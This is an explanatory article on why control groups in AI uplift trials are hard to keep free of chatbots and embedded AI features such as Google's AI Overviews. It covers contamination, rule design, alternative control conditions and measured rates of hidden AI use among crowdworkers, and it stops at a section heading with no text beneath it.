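# Keeping control groups free of AI assistance as chatbots become ubiquitous

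## What is a no-AI control group, and why is it hard to keep?

A no-AI control group is a set of people in an experiment who do a task without AI, so that researchers can compare them with people who do the same task with it. AI here means large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Much of what researchers know about how AI affects its users, such as how much faster office workers become or how much less students learn, comes from these comparisons. They assume that the control group worked without AI, which has become hard to ensure because many participants already have a chatbot on their phone or computer.

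### How a randomised trial measures an effect

Suppose a university wants to know whether a chatbot helps students write better essays. It could compare students who use one with students who do not, but the two groups probably differ in other ways. The users might be weak writers looking for help, or keen ones who try every new tool. Comparing the same students under different conditions has a similar weakness. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes pilot data in which students scored much higher on assignments, where AI was available, than on supervised exams without it. Assignments and exams also differ in format, stakes and timing, so the gap is weak evidence of AI's effect.

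In a randomised controlled trial, the university recruits, say, 200 students, and a computer randomly assigns half to a treatment group, which may use the chatbot, and half to a control group, which may not. Because assignment doesn't depend on talent or motivation, groups of a reasonable size come out similar on average, even in respects that nobody thought to measure. All the students get the same question and the same time, and markers grade the essays without knowing which group wrote them. If the treatment group averages 68 points and the control group 62, the university estimates that chatbot access raises scores by six points. Part of that difference could be luck, and statistical tests indicate how big a difference luck alone would plausibly produce.

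The control group is meant to show how the treatment group would have done without the chatbot. Nobody can observe that directly, because a student can't write the same essay for the first time both with and without a chatbot, so the university uses the control group's 62 points as an estimate. If some of those points came from a chatbot, the university can no longer answer its question from the comparison, however well it ran the rest of the study.

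### Who asks, and what they do with the answer

In AI policy, an experiment like this is called a human uplift study. These studies, usually randomised trials, measure how much access to AI changes what people can do. The name is a little misleading, because "uplift" implies improvement and some trials find none. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such trials, notes that some organisations use the term for any gain in human performance, while the UK government's AI Security Institute uses it for help with harmful tasks. The experimental logic is the same under both definitions.

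Economists use these trials to study work. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, ran an online trial much like the essay example with 1,174 adults in Argentina. Participants received an email from a fictional boss, used several sources of information to diagnose a business problem, and wrote a reply proposing a solution. Only some had an AI assistant built into the page. Access to the assistant closed about three-quarters of the performance gap between people with more and less education. Such results matter to employers, while schools also need to know whether people who get help from AI still learn anything.

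AI developers and governments want to know how dangerous a model is, but a model can do well on a written biology test without being much use to an amateur in a lab. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but that it was unclear what this meant for novices doing physical lab work. Uplift studies address that question directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, commissioned by the AI Security Institute, reports a similar study of hacking, a randomised trial with 157 participants that ran from September 2025 to January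 2026. Results like these inform decisions about whether to release a model and with what safeguards.

### Contamination, spillover and compliance

AI can affect a control group in two main ways. Contamination occurs when people in the group use AI themselves. In the essay trial, a control student might open a chatbot in another browser tab and ask for an outline. Spillover is indirect. A student in the treatment group might tell a friend in the control group about an argument the chatbot suggested, and the friend might then use it without using AI. Spillover is most likely where participants know one another, as in a classroom or an office.

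Compliance means doing what one's assigned group requires. A control student who uses the chatbot fails to comply, and so does a treatment student who writes the essay without it. Both failures make the two groups more alike.

Medical researchers have dealt with contamination for decades. Torgerson (2001), in *Contamination in trials*, gives the example of a diet trial in which people in the control group hear about the new diet and adopt it themselves. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* covered 234 articles on mental-health trials published between 2000 and 2015. Only 23 of the trials measured how many control participants had received the treatment. Among those 23, the median was 13%, and the middle half of the trials ranged from 5% to 33%. These figures may not represent the trials that never measured contamination, and a course of therapy is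 very different from a chatbot, but they suggest that completely uncontaminated control groups were not the norm even before chatbots.

AI reaches control groups differently from the treatments in the mental-health trials. Those treatments mostly reached control participants through other people, when clinicians delivered both the new treatment and the comparison, or when clinicians and participants in different groups talked to each other. Control participants in an AI study can get the treatment on their own. In a trial of an unlicensed drug, the researchers hold the supply and participants generally cannot buy it elsewhere, but researchers in an AI study control only the chatbot they provide. Participants may already have another one open, and may come across AI without looking for it, since search engines and office software now include it.

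Control participants can have a motive to use AI as well as access to it. Many drug trials give the control group a placebo, so that nobody knows who is getting the drug. There is no convincing placebo for a chatbot, so people who must work without AI know that they are missing out. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* notes that even in medicine, control participants learn from the trial's own information materials that a treatment may work, and some then seek it out. AI also helps at once, whereas a diet takes months to work. In the Argentine trial, participants could earn up to 25,000 pesos (about 18 US dollars) depending on their performance. That was more than 15 hours' pay at the local minimum wage, for a session designed to take 20 minutes. Researchers offer such rewards so that people will take the task seriously, but the rewards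 also give control participants a reason to cheat.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether people learn less about a new programming tool when an AI assistant helps them use it. The researchers recruited only programmers who had already tried AI coding assistants, so everyone in the control group knew where to find one. In a first pilot with 39 people from a crowdwork platform (a website that pays people for short online tasks), 35% of the control group used AI despite being told not to. The researchers made the rule stricter and more explicit for a second pilot with 107 people, but about 25% of the control group still used AI. They then moved to another platform that allowed screen recording, and the recordings showed no AI use in the control group. Two small pilots cannot establish a general rate, but they show that a clear instruction may be far from enough.

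### What practitioners report

People who run uplift studies regard keeping control groups free of AI as one of the characteristic difficulties of their work. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is an interview study that RAND, a US research organisation, published in March 2026 and revised in May as *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*. The team approached 53 experts and interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025. The interviews covered 16 studies, 15 of them randomised trials. The median sample was 110 people, with a range from under 20 to nearly 5,000. Biology was the most common subject, and seven studies looked in some way at worst-case misuse. Three of the 16 studies were unlikely ever to be made public, for commercial or security reasons, which is a large part of why interviews were useful.

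One interviewee said that control participants in a drug trial probably have no way to get the drug, so cheating should be a much bigger issue in AI studies, especially when the control group has internet access. Paskov and colleagues place contamination and spillover in the middle of a three-level scale because they judge that the threat is familiar from earlier trials but the standard remedies no longer deal with it adequately. This is expert judgement from a small, mostly American sample with only one interviewee from an AI company. It does not measure how often contamination occurs, but it is good evidence that people with direct experience of these trials do not consider the problem solved.

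The interviews also show a tension between realism and control. A study that lets people work over weeks, in their usual setting and with their usual tools, is more likely to show what AI does in ordinary life, but it also gives the control group weeks to consult a chatbot or compare notes with the treatment group. A two-hour task in a supervised room largely avoids this, but it doesn't resemble how most people work. Paskov and colleagues note that incentives pose the same dilemma. Strong rewards imitate the motivation people have outside the study, but they may also give control participants more reason to break the rules than weak rewards would.

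No single design suits every study. A lab might reasonably accept an artificial task to be sure that its control group isn't using AI. An employer who wants to know what will happen across a whole department might prefer a realistic task and a less certain control group, provided it knows whether the resulting estimate is likely to be too high or too low.

### Which way the error runs

Contamination usually makes the measured effect smaller than the true one. If some control students in the essay trial secretly use the chatbot and it helps them, the control average rises above 62 and the six-point difference shrinks, even though the chatbot is just as useful. The size of this change depends on how many control students use the chatbot and how much they gain from it. Torgerson adds that the reduced effect may be too small to distinguish from chance, and researchers may then reject a treatment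 that works. Many uplift studies have around 100 participants, so even without contamination they can distinguish only fairly large effects from chance.

Whether this matters depends on the study's purpose. An employer who sees a clear gain in a contaminated trial need not worry much, because the true gain is probably larger. Researchers often call such an estimate conservative, which is fair in this case.

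In safety testing, contamination of the control group can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a developer tests whether novices get further on a hazardous task with its new model than with only the internet. If some of the internet-only group secretly use AI, the two groups perform alike, and the developer may conclude that the model adds little risk. This mistake would favour releasing the model with weaker safeguards. A null result caused by contamination also looks just like a genuine one. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in how many novices completed their laboratory workflow. The low reported use of AI tools in their internet-only group, 4 of 76 people, is therefore important for interpreting that result.

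In studies of learning, contamination can hide a harm. In the main experiment by Shen and Tamkin, 52 programmers completed tasks with an unfamiliar code library and then took a quiz on it without AI. Those who had used the AI assistant for the tasks scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin attribute the control group's higher scores to running into errors and fixing them unaided. A control participant who pasted in AI-written code would have missed that experience and probably scored more like the treatment group. On the first platform, participants had also used AI to answer the quiz, which can hide a lack of knowledge in either group. If the main experiment had run there, the harm might have looked much smaller, and a school or employer could have concluded that AI assistance does little harm to learning.

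Contamination usually shrinks the measured effect of AI, but there are exceptions. Control participants may use a better AI on their own than the one the study provides. Shen and Tamkin's assistant ran on GPT-4o and the Argentine trial's on GPT-4.1, both older models, so a control participant with a newer one might outperform the treatment group. If enough did, a real benefit could look like a loss. The effect of contamination is even harder to predict when a study compares different kinds of people. The Argentine trial measured how far AI narrows the gap between more and less educated participants, using the control group's gap as the starting point. If the better-educated controls were more likely to use AI in secret, that starting gap would look too wide and the trial would overstate the narrowing, whereas secret use mainly by less educated controls would lead it to understate the narrowing.

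## What counts as "no AI" when search engines and office software contain it?

Before researchers can look for contamination, they have to decide what counts as using AI. This was fairly easy when it meant opening ChatGPT. But a control student in the essay trial might now google the causes of the First World War and read the paragraph at the top of the page. A language model may well have written that paragraph, though the student didn't ask for it and may not know. Unless the trial's rules were written carefully, they may not settle whether the student has broken them.

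### Where the models are

Embedded AI is a language model built into a product that people use for something else. Most kinds of software that a participant might open during a task now include it, usually alongside older features that look similar.

| Product | What the embedded AI does | Older help in the same place |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Writes a summary above the results, or answers in a chat | Ranked links, spelling suggestions |
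| Web browser | Summarises the open page and answers questions about it | Searching for a word on the page |
| Word processor and email | Drafts, shortens and rewrites text | Spelling and grammar checks |
| Operating system | Rewrites selected text in many different apps | Built-in dictionary |
| Grammar checker | Rewrites sentences or writes new ones | Underlining of errors |
| Code editor | Writes whole functions and explains errors | Completion of variable names |
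| Phone keyboard | Rewrites or drafts messages | Autocorrect |
| Legal or medical reference service | Answers questions in full sentences | Keyword search |

Most of these features arrived within a few years. GitHub Copilot, which completes code, became available to programmers in 2021. In 2023 Microsoft put its Copilot assistant into Word and Outlook, Grammarly began to generate text as well as correct it, and the legal databases Lexis and Westlaw added AI research assistants. Apple added Writing Tools to recent iPhones and Macs in 2024. Some of these features need a subscription or a new device, so two people in the same control group may be using quite different software.

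Search matters most, because almost any control group with internet access will use it. Google shows AI Overviews, which are summaries above its search results, in most countries. According to Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, they appear when its systems determine that generative AI would be especially helpful, so the searcher doesn't choose them. On a phone, a person can expand an Overview, type a follow-up question and continue in AI Mode, a chat version of Google's search engine, which already has the context of the original search. A control participant can therefore go from an ordinary search to a chatbot conversation without leaving Google.

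### Who can switch them off

Google describes AI Overviews as a core feature that users cannot turn off, though they can select the "Web" filter after a search to see only text links. Google's Search Labs has a switch for experimental AI features, but turning it off doesn't remove all Overviews, according to Engadget's *How to turn off Google's AI Overviews in web searches*. A participant who has turned off that switch might mistakenly believe that their searches are free of AI.

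On computers, a more lasting method is to make the Web filter the default for searches from Chrome's address bar, as Corbett (2026) explains in *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search, But You Can Avoid It*. With this setting, Corbett lost top news stories, the boxes of basic facts that Google shows beside some results, and the use of the search bar as a calculator. A control group restricted to the Web filter therefore has a slightly poorer search engine than people had before AI Overviews existed, which could make AI look a little more useful by comparison. Researchers could instead choose a different search engine. Several, including DuckDuckGo, let users switch AI summaries off, according to CivAI's *How to: Turn off Google AI Overviews*.

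Institutions don't necessarily have more control over AI search features than individuals do. *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Google would withdraw its search engine from schools that banned its AI features. Google replied that it was giving schools "more choice, not less", and that its AI search features would guide pupils through problems instead of supplying quick answers. If the report is right, a researcher running a trial in a school can't just ask the IT department for Google without AI. Android Authority reported in June 2026 that website owners could keep their pages out of Google's AI search features. Researchers who put task materials online could use this option to stop AI Overviews from drawing on them, but it wouldn't affect the rest of the web.

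People can usually change the settings of office software on their own laptops, but an employer or university often controls the settings on its accounts. Some settings apply to only one device, so a student who disables an assistant on a laptop may still have it on a phone. Researchers need to check the products and accounts that participants will use, and check them again during a long study.

Checking Google's search page for AI features once isn't enough, because the page can change during a study. In early November 2026, *Google spent months pushing AI mode* (Steele, 2026) reported that a user had found a version of Google without AI Mode in a private browsing window. Ten days later, *Google Testing Dropping AI Mode Again* (Schwartz, 2026) described a test that removed the AI Mode tab and the box for follow-up questions in AI Overviews. By the end of the month, a button on Google's home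 page switched between ordinary search and AI Mode, according to *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like* (Schwartz, 2026). Companies typically run such tests on only some of their users, so two control participants following the same instructions on the same day could see different pages. A screenshot in the instructions could also be out of date before the study ended.

### Hiding AI Overviews on people's own computers

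Researchers can also change the page themselves. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested whether AI Overviews stop people from visiting the websites below them. They built a Chrome extension and, in January 2026, recruited Americans through Prolific, a crowdwork platform. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. The extension randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of Google for two weeks. In one group, 396 people saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension deleted each AI Overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched. Agarwal and Sen call the people with ordinary Google their control group, but that group could still see AI Overviews, so "ordinary-search group" and "hidden-Overview group"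 are clearer names here.

The extension also recorded when an Overview would have appeared, so the researchers could compare the same kinds of searches in both groups. The figures here come from the paper's June 2026 revision, as reported by the marketing news site PPC Land, and differ slightly from those in the April draft. About 41% of the 68,089 searches triggered an Overview. On those searches, Overviews cut clicks to outside websites by about 40%, from an average of 0.62 per search in the hidden-Overview group to 0.37 in the ordinary-search group. The share of searches with no such click was 73% with Overviews and 54% without. On searches that triggered no Overview, the groups behaved alike, as they should if the extension changed nothing else.

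Participants hardly noticed that the extension had hidden AI Overviews, which is the most useful finding for anyone running a no-AI control group. In both groups, over 95% said at the end that they had seen no change to their search page or weren't sure. Agarwal and Sen read the comments of those who were unsure and found nobody who had worked out what the extension did. The hidden-Overview group was about as satisfied with Google as the ordinary-search group, and no more likely to drop out. For AI Overviews, this design comes close to the placebo that chatbot trials lack, because people who don't know something is missing have little reason to look for a replacement.

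The AI Mode group was much less cooperative. Many of its members uninstalled the extension or bypassed it to get back to plain results, and those who stayed rated their satisfaction more than a point lower on a five-point scale. They probably resisted because the study had disrupted a habit, which is also a likely reason for control participants to cheat by using AI. Taking a chatbot away from someone who uses it every day would probably provoke more resistance than quietly deleting a summary.

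The extension worked only in Chrome on a computer, and it didn't stop anyone from opening a chatbot. The method also requires participants who are willing to install software that records their browsing. Agarwal and Sen planned for about 1,500 participants in their pre-registration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026). According to PPC Land, 3,710 people started the screening survey and 1,065 joined the study. Most of the others didn't meet the entry criteria, but 447 either left the survey unfinished or didn't install the extension. The experiment shows that researchers can remove one kind of embedded AI remotely. But it measured clicks and satisfaction and gave participants no task to complete, so it doesn't show how much a control group's scores would rise if researchers left that AI in.

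### Seeing AI and using it

A control student who asks a chatbot for an outline or presses a "rewrite" button in Word is using AI deliberately. A student who runs a search and finds an AI Overview in the results has only been exposed to AI, and has followed a reasonable reading of the rules. Clearer rules and supervision might reduce deliberate use, but honest participants will still see AI Overviews unless the researchers remove them.

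Incidental exposure is also very common, so a control group with ordinary Google is, for practical purposes, a group that sees AI-written text. If 41% of searches trigger an Overview and searches are independent, someone has a 93% chance of seeing at least one Overview in five searches and over 99% in ten. Real searches aren't independent, since a person working on one topic tends to make similar queries, but the chance could easily be higher for a research task. Agarwal and Sen studied everyday browsing, which includes searches for a shop or a login page. They cite a study by Aral and colleagues in which 67% of a curated set of queries produced an Overview.

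Seeing an AI Overview probably has some effect. The fall in clicks suggests that many people get what they need from the Overview without clicking further, although some may have given up or found the answer in the snippets under the links. Researchers also can't rely on participants to report this exposure afterwards. If people don't notice when Overviews disappear for two weeks, they may not remember whether they read one on a particular day.

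Older writing aids pose a different problem, because a ban on everything that contains a language model would cover some of them too. Gmail has used a neural language model to suggest the ends of sentences since 2018. The iPhone's autocorrect has used the same broad type of model as ChatGPT since 2023, so a literal ban would forbid typing on an iPhone with the default settings.

A better test is what the software contributes. A spelling checker corrects a word that the student has already chosen, while a chatbot can supply the argument, the facts and the sentences. Whether to allow tools in between, such as those that rewrite a sentence or translate a paragraph, depends on what the study measures. A sentence rewriter could change the result considerably if the markers grade style, but it would hardly matter if they only count correct historical facts. Banning too much can also distort the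 result. Students used spelling checkers long before ChatGPT, so a control group without them would do worse than students did in, say, 2019, and the trial would exaggerate what the chatbot adds.

### Writing a rule that people can follow

Some uplift studies have let participants decide what counts as AI, or at least have published too little for readers to tell. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The five people in the control group could use "non-AI resources from the internet only", but the paper doesn't explain what they should do about AI summaries in search results. The researchers watched participants throughout, so an observer could have stepped in, but would have needed to know whether the rules allowed those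 summaries.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study at Amazon, with 527 usable participants or teams. People without access to the model had internet access "via a traditional search engine". A reader can't tell whether "traditional" meant a search engine without AI summaries or just something like Google as opposed to ChatGPT, and the two would make rather different control groups.

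For the essay trial, a usable rule might look like this:

> Please write this essay without generative AI. That means any software that writes, rewrites, translates or summarises text for you, or answers your questions in its own words, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. The rule also covers AI tools inside search engines, browsers, word processors and keyboards, on any device. You may use ordinary websites, a dictionary, and a spelling checker that corrects one word at a time. Please don't accept suggestions longer than one word. To search the web, use the link on this page, which opens Google with the Web filter on. If you see an AI summary anyway, skip it and go to the websites below. At the end, tick the box to tell us that you saw one. If you aren't sure whether a tool is allowed, ask us before you use it. If you use AI by accident, please tell us. We will pay you the same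 amount either way.

The rule defines AI by what it does and gives brand names only as examples, because a list of products would soon go out of date. It also specifies what participants may use. Otherwise, a cautious student might turn off the spelling checker while another kept using a sentence rewriter, and members of the control group would be following different rules. Incidental exposure has a separate instruction and tick box, so that students can report AI output that a search engine showed them unprompted without admitting to cheating.

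A programming trial would need a different second paragraph, perhaps allowing the editor to complete variable names but not whole lines. Researchers can test a draft by describing borderline cases to people like their participants and asking which ones the rule allows. If the answers vary, the wording needs revising. The treatment group should have the same rule about spelling checkers and other ordinary tools, so that access to AI is the only planned difference between the groups. A clear rule doesn't make people obey it, but it lets both participants and researchers recognise when someone has broken it.

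### Three control groups, three questions

The right rule also depends on what the researchers want to compare AI with. The strictest option is to allow no outside tools, as in a closed-book exam. This shows what people can do with only their own knowledge and skill, so it suits research on learning, where the worry is that people who rely on AI can't manage without it. Shen and Tamkin's final quiz came close to this condition, but both groups took it as a measure of the outcome. A closed-book rule for the control group is fairly easy to enforce, because any visible device is a violation. But it is a poor guide to ordinary work. If the essay trial compared students who had a chatbot with students who had nothing, part of the six-point gain might come from being able to look things up.

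The second option is to allow the internet but remove generative AI, which isolates what AI adds to the tools people had before it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used this design. The study was by Scale AI, a company that tests AI models and supplies training data, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, each worked only with AI or only without it.

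When working without AI, participants could search the internet but had to use Google's Web tab to avoid AI Overviews. The study's own platform hosted the AI models and logged every request to them, which would have exposed any control participant who used those models. It couldn't detect a chatbot on someone's phone, and Zhang and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out AI use outside the platform. They argue that it was unlikely for the written tasks, because most of the people doing them were staff who worked in person for hourly pay, with no bonus for good answers. This is a sensible precaution and differs from the Argentine trial's generous rewards, but it shows only that these participants had little reason to use AI secretly, and it doesn't cover the programming tasks.

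The results put a rough limit on how much the control group could have secretly used AI. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it. If secret users did as well as the treatment group and everyone else got every question wrong, secret use on about 29% of the control group's work would be enough to produce the 5%. The real share was probably lower, since honest novices presumably got some questions right. Any secret use would have made the measured benefit of AI too small, so it can't explain the large difference between the groups.

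Even this fairly careful control condition had gaps. Participants took notes in Google Docs, where Google offers AI writing help, and the paper doesn't mention whether the researchers disabled it. A few participants found questions from two of the problem sets posted online in full. The researchers stopped collecting data early for one set, and for the other they asked people not to look at the answers. The Web tab removes the AI summary above the search results, but some of the pages listed may contain AI-written text. Researchers who own the network can also block AI sites with a firewall, as Hong and colleagues did, but this doesn't remove any AI-written text on the sites that remain accessible.

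The third option is usual practice, in which the control group carries on as normal with whatever AI that includes. Agarwal and Sen's ordinary-search group, for example, saw Google as Google presented it, so the comparison showed how Overviews change the way people search today. Under this design, control participants may consult a chatbot. An employer deciding whether to buy a new assistant for staff who already use ChatGPT would want this comparison, because a trial against no AI would count gains the staff already get from ChatGPT as benefits of the new product.

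In safety testing, the choice between these control groups can decide whether a model appears dangerous. Gupta and colleagues measure a model's contribution against what people could achieve with public tools such as internet search, open literature and community forums. In their comparison of company safety policies, they quote Meta's baseline as "textbooks, internet, existing AI". Suppose a new model is as helpful as last year's chatbots. It could show a large uplift over the internet alone but would show none over existing AI. Both results would be correct, because the first indicates how much risk AI has added in total and the second how much this release adds. A developer that uses only the second comparison could release a series of slightly better models, each with a negligible uplift, while the total risk kept growing.

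Usual practice also changes quickly. A control group recruited in 2023 might have contained few regular chatbot users, while one recruited the same way today would contain many. Researchers who choose this design need to record which AI tools the control group used and how much, or nobody will be able to compare their results with later ones. They could also run two control groups, one with the internet but no generative AI and one following usual practice. The difference between the two estimates what existing AI contributes, and comparing the treatment group with the usual-practice group estimates what the new model adds. But splitting an uplift study of typical size into three groups would leave only about 33 people in each.

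## How often do study participants use AI without saying so?

Researchers began to measure hidden AI use among study participants in mid-2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on MTurk, Amazon's crowdwork platform, a dollar each to summarise the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words. They chose this task partly because it is laborious for a person and easy for a chatbot. The instructions didn't mention AI, so workers who used it broke no rule. The 44 workers produced 46 usable summaries.

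The researchers built their own AI-text detector because a commercial one had recognised only six of ten summaries that they made with ChatGPT. They had 128 summaries of the same 16 abstracts that people wrote for an earlier study, before ChatGPT existed, and they generated another 320 with ChatGPT. They trained a small language model to tell the two kinds apart, and it was right 99% of the time on summaries it hadn't seen. When they ran it on the 46 new summaries, it rated 21 (46%) as more likely AI-written than not, including 15 (33%) that it rated at least 98% likely to be AI-written.

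The often-quoted range of 33 to 46% reflects only the difference between two cut-offs. Accounting for the small number of workers as well widens the plausible range to 20 to 61%.

As a check, the task page recorded keystrokes and pastes, which the detector did not use. Workers typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the detector labelled all five as human. Another 13 contained pasted text but hardly any wording from the abstract, and the detector labelled ten of those as AI-written. These samples are small, but they give some support to the detector's labels.

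In July 2023 a larger team repeated the task on Prolific, again without a rule about AI. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated AI use at 33 to 35%, depending on how they converted the detector's probabilities into a share. The sample is 168 workers in the preprint and 161 in the version published in 2025.

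Later that month, the researchers randomly assigned 720 more workers to nine versions of the task and measured AI use in three ways. Among workers who were neither asked to avoid AI nor hindered from using it, the detector put AI use at 28%. Only 16% admitted it afterwards, and 11% left strong signs, such as finishing impossibly fast or pasting in fragments of ChatGPT's web page. Asking workers directly not to use AI lowered the detector's estimate only to 24%, but the share who admitted using it fell to 3%. Each version had about 80 workers, so these figures are rough, but the request seems to have reduced admissions more than actual use. When the researchers combined the request with an obstacle, either disabling copy and paste or showing the abstract as an image, the detector's estimate fell to 16%.

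### Answers from before and after ChatGPT

Another way to measure AI use is to compare answers from before ChatGPT's release, when AI can't have written them, with answers from afterwards. Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025), in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, collected free-text answers from four surveys run in 2021 and three run in 2023 and 2024. They asked four of OpenAI's language models whether AI had written each answer. The best detector, GPT-3.5 Turbo, flagged an average of 6% of the 2021 answers, all of which must be false positives, and 31% of the later ones.

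If the false positive rate stayed at 6% and the detector missed nothing, about 26% of the later answers came from AI. But the rate ranged from 1% to 14% across the four early surveys, and using those figures instead gives estimates from 19% to 30%. The surveys also differed in topic, and two of the early ones recruited people through Reddit and Craigslist, while the later ones used MTurk and Prolific.

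Other methods gave very different estimates. GPT-4 flagged 42% of the 2021 answers, which makes it close to useless for this purpose. Zhang, Katoh and Pei also had language models answer the survey questions, then looked for participants' answers that closely resembled the models' answers. At the strictest setting, this flagged under 0.5% of the early answers and 2 to 3% of the later ones. This method finds only near-copies, so its estimate is a minimum. Both approaches show a rise after 2022, but their estimates of its size differ by a factor of about ten.

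### Asking people, and reading their chats

The simplest method is to ask participants. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, surveyed people on Prolific, and 34% said they had used language models to help answer open-ended survey questions. This figure doesn't measure the share of answers that AI wrote. According to Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, about 800 people took part, roughly a quarter used AI sometimes and under 10% used it very often. The most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts, and many also used AI when they found the instructions unclear.

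For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) recruited 408 Prolific workers in the United States, Britain and Canada who used ChatGPT at least weekly. The workers shared their ChatGPT histories and their records of completed studies, which the researchers matched by time. When a worker had messaged ChatGPT during a study, the researchers used a language model to classify whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of the answer. In a sample of 100 such studies, the model's classification matched a human coder's in 88.

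The workers made 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, and used ChatGPT for 7,100 of them, or 1%. Yet 68% of the workers used it at least once, which is possible because they averaged over 1,700 submissions each. Twenty-one people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and without them the rate would have been 0.4%. A control group's rate could therefore depend a good deal on whether one or two of these heavy users sign up.

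This is the most direct evidence available, but it could understate or overstate how much participants use AI. About three-quarters of the workers also used another chatbot more than once a month, and the researchers didn't see those conversations. However, weekly ChatGPT users probably rely on AI more than the average Prolific worker. People with something to hide might have refused to share their records, but those who declined the second request used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed.

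The 1% figure is probably too low for a no-AI control group. It is an average across more than 127,000 studies, and participants were more likely to get help from ChatGPT in longer and better-paid ones. Uplift studies tend to be long, and some pay well. But the figure may also include use that the researchers running those studies allowed, since Sehgal and colleagues rarely knew the rules.

The same team surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers in July 2026. When asked directly, 11% said they had used AI to help complete a Prolific study. Most of the sample instead took a list experiment, in which people see several statements and report only how many are true of them. Some people's lists include an extra statement about AI use, and the difference in average counts between lists with and without it estimates how common AI use is without anyone having to admit it. The estimate was 14%, and its difference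 from the direct answer could be due to chance.

Both figures look low compared with the chat histories. Of the workers who shared their histories, 68% had used ChatGPT in a study. In a follow-up survey, 63% of respondents used ChatGPT at least weekly. If 68% of those weekly users had also used it in a study, that would be at least 43% of the whole sample. Concealment may not explain the entire gap, because the workers who shared their histories were experienced and others may have forgotten one occasion among hundreds.

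### The estimates side by side

The table below adds estimates from studies that used other methods. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same short privacy survey on Prolific and MTurk. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026) uses keystroke records from 928 Prolific participants. The Argentine trial by Cruces and colleagues is the only one in the table that measured AI use in the control group of an uplift study.

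Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, wrote of "evidently LLM-mediated responses in up to 45% of submissions". In their pilot study, 45% was the share of participants who copied or pasted anything on a page with an open question. People copy and paste for many reasons, so the figure is an upper limit. The version published in 2026 more carefully describes the responses as potential cases. In the main study, which blocked pasting, 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste.

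| Study | Setting | Date | Sample | Method | Rule on AI | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | MTurk, summarising | June 2023 | 44 workers | Purpose-built detector | None | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Prolific, summarising | July 2023 | 161 or 168 workers | Purpose-built detector | None | 33–35% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Prolific, summarising | July 2023 | About 80 workers | Purpose-built detector | Asked not to use AI | 24% |
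| Zhang, Katoh and Pei | MTurk and Prolific, three surveys | 2023–24 | 1,884 answers | Language model as detector | – | 31% flagged, against 6% in 2021 |
| Zhang, Xu and Alvero | Prolific, open-ended questions in general | By 2024 | About 800 people | Self-report | – | 34% had ever used it |
| Rilla and colleagues | Prolific, one open question | By 2025 | Pilot study | Any copying or pasting | No safeguards | 45% at most |
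| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | Prolific, three studies | May–July 2025 | 928 people | Keystrokes and pastes | Deterrents | About 9% |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, privacy survey | July–August 2025 | 50 people | Pastes and self-report | None | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, privacy survey | July–August 2025 | 50 people | Pastes and self-report | Asked not to use AI | 0% |
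| Xu and Malkin | MTurk, privacy survey | July–August 2025 | 49 people | Pastes and self-report | None | 84% |
| Cruces and colleagues | Online work task, Argentina | Published 2026 | Control group | Direct evidence and jumps in word count | No assistant provided | 13% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, all kinds of studies | December 2022–February 2026 | 712,930 submissions | ChatGPT histories | – | 1% of submissions |
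| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, any study | July 2026 | 2,500 people | Direct question or list experiment | – | 11% or 14% had ever used it |

A dash means that the estimate covers several studies, which may have had different rules.

### Why the rates differ so much

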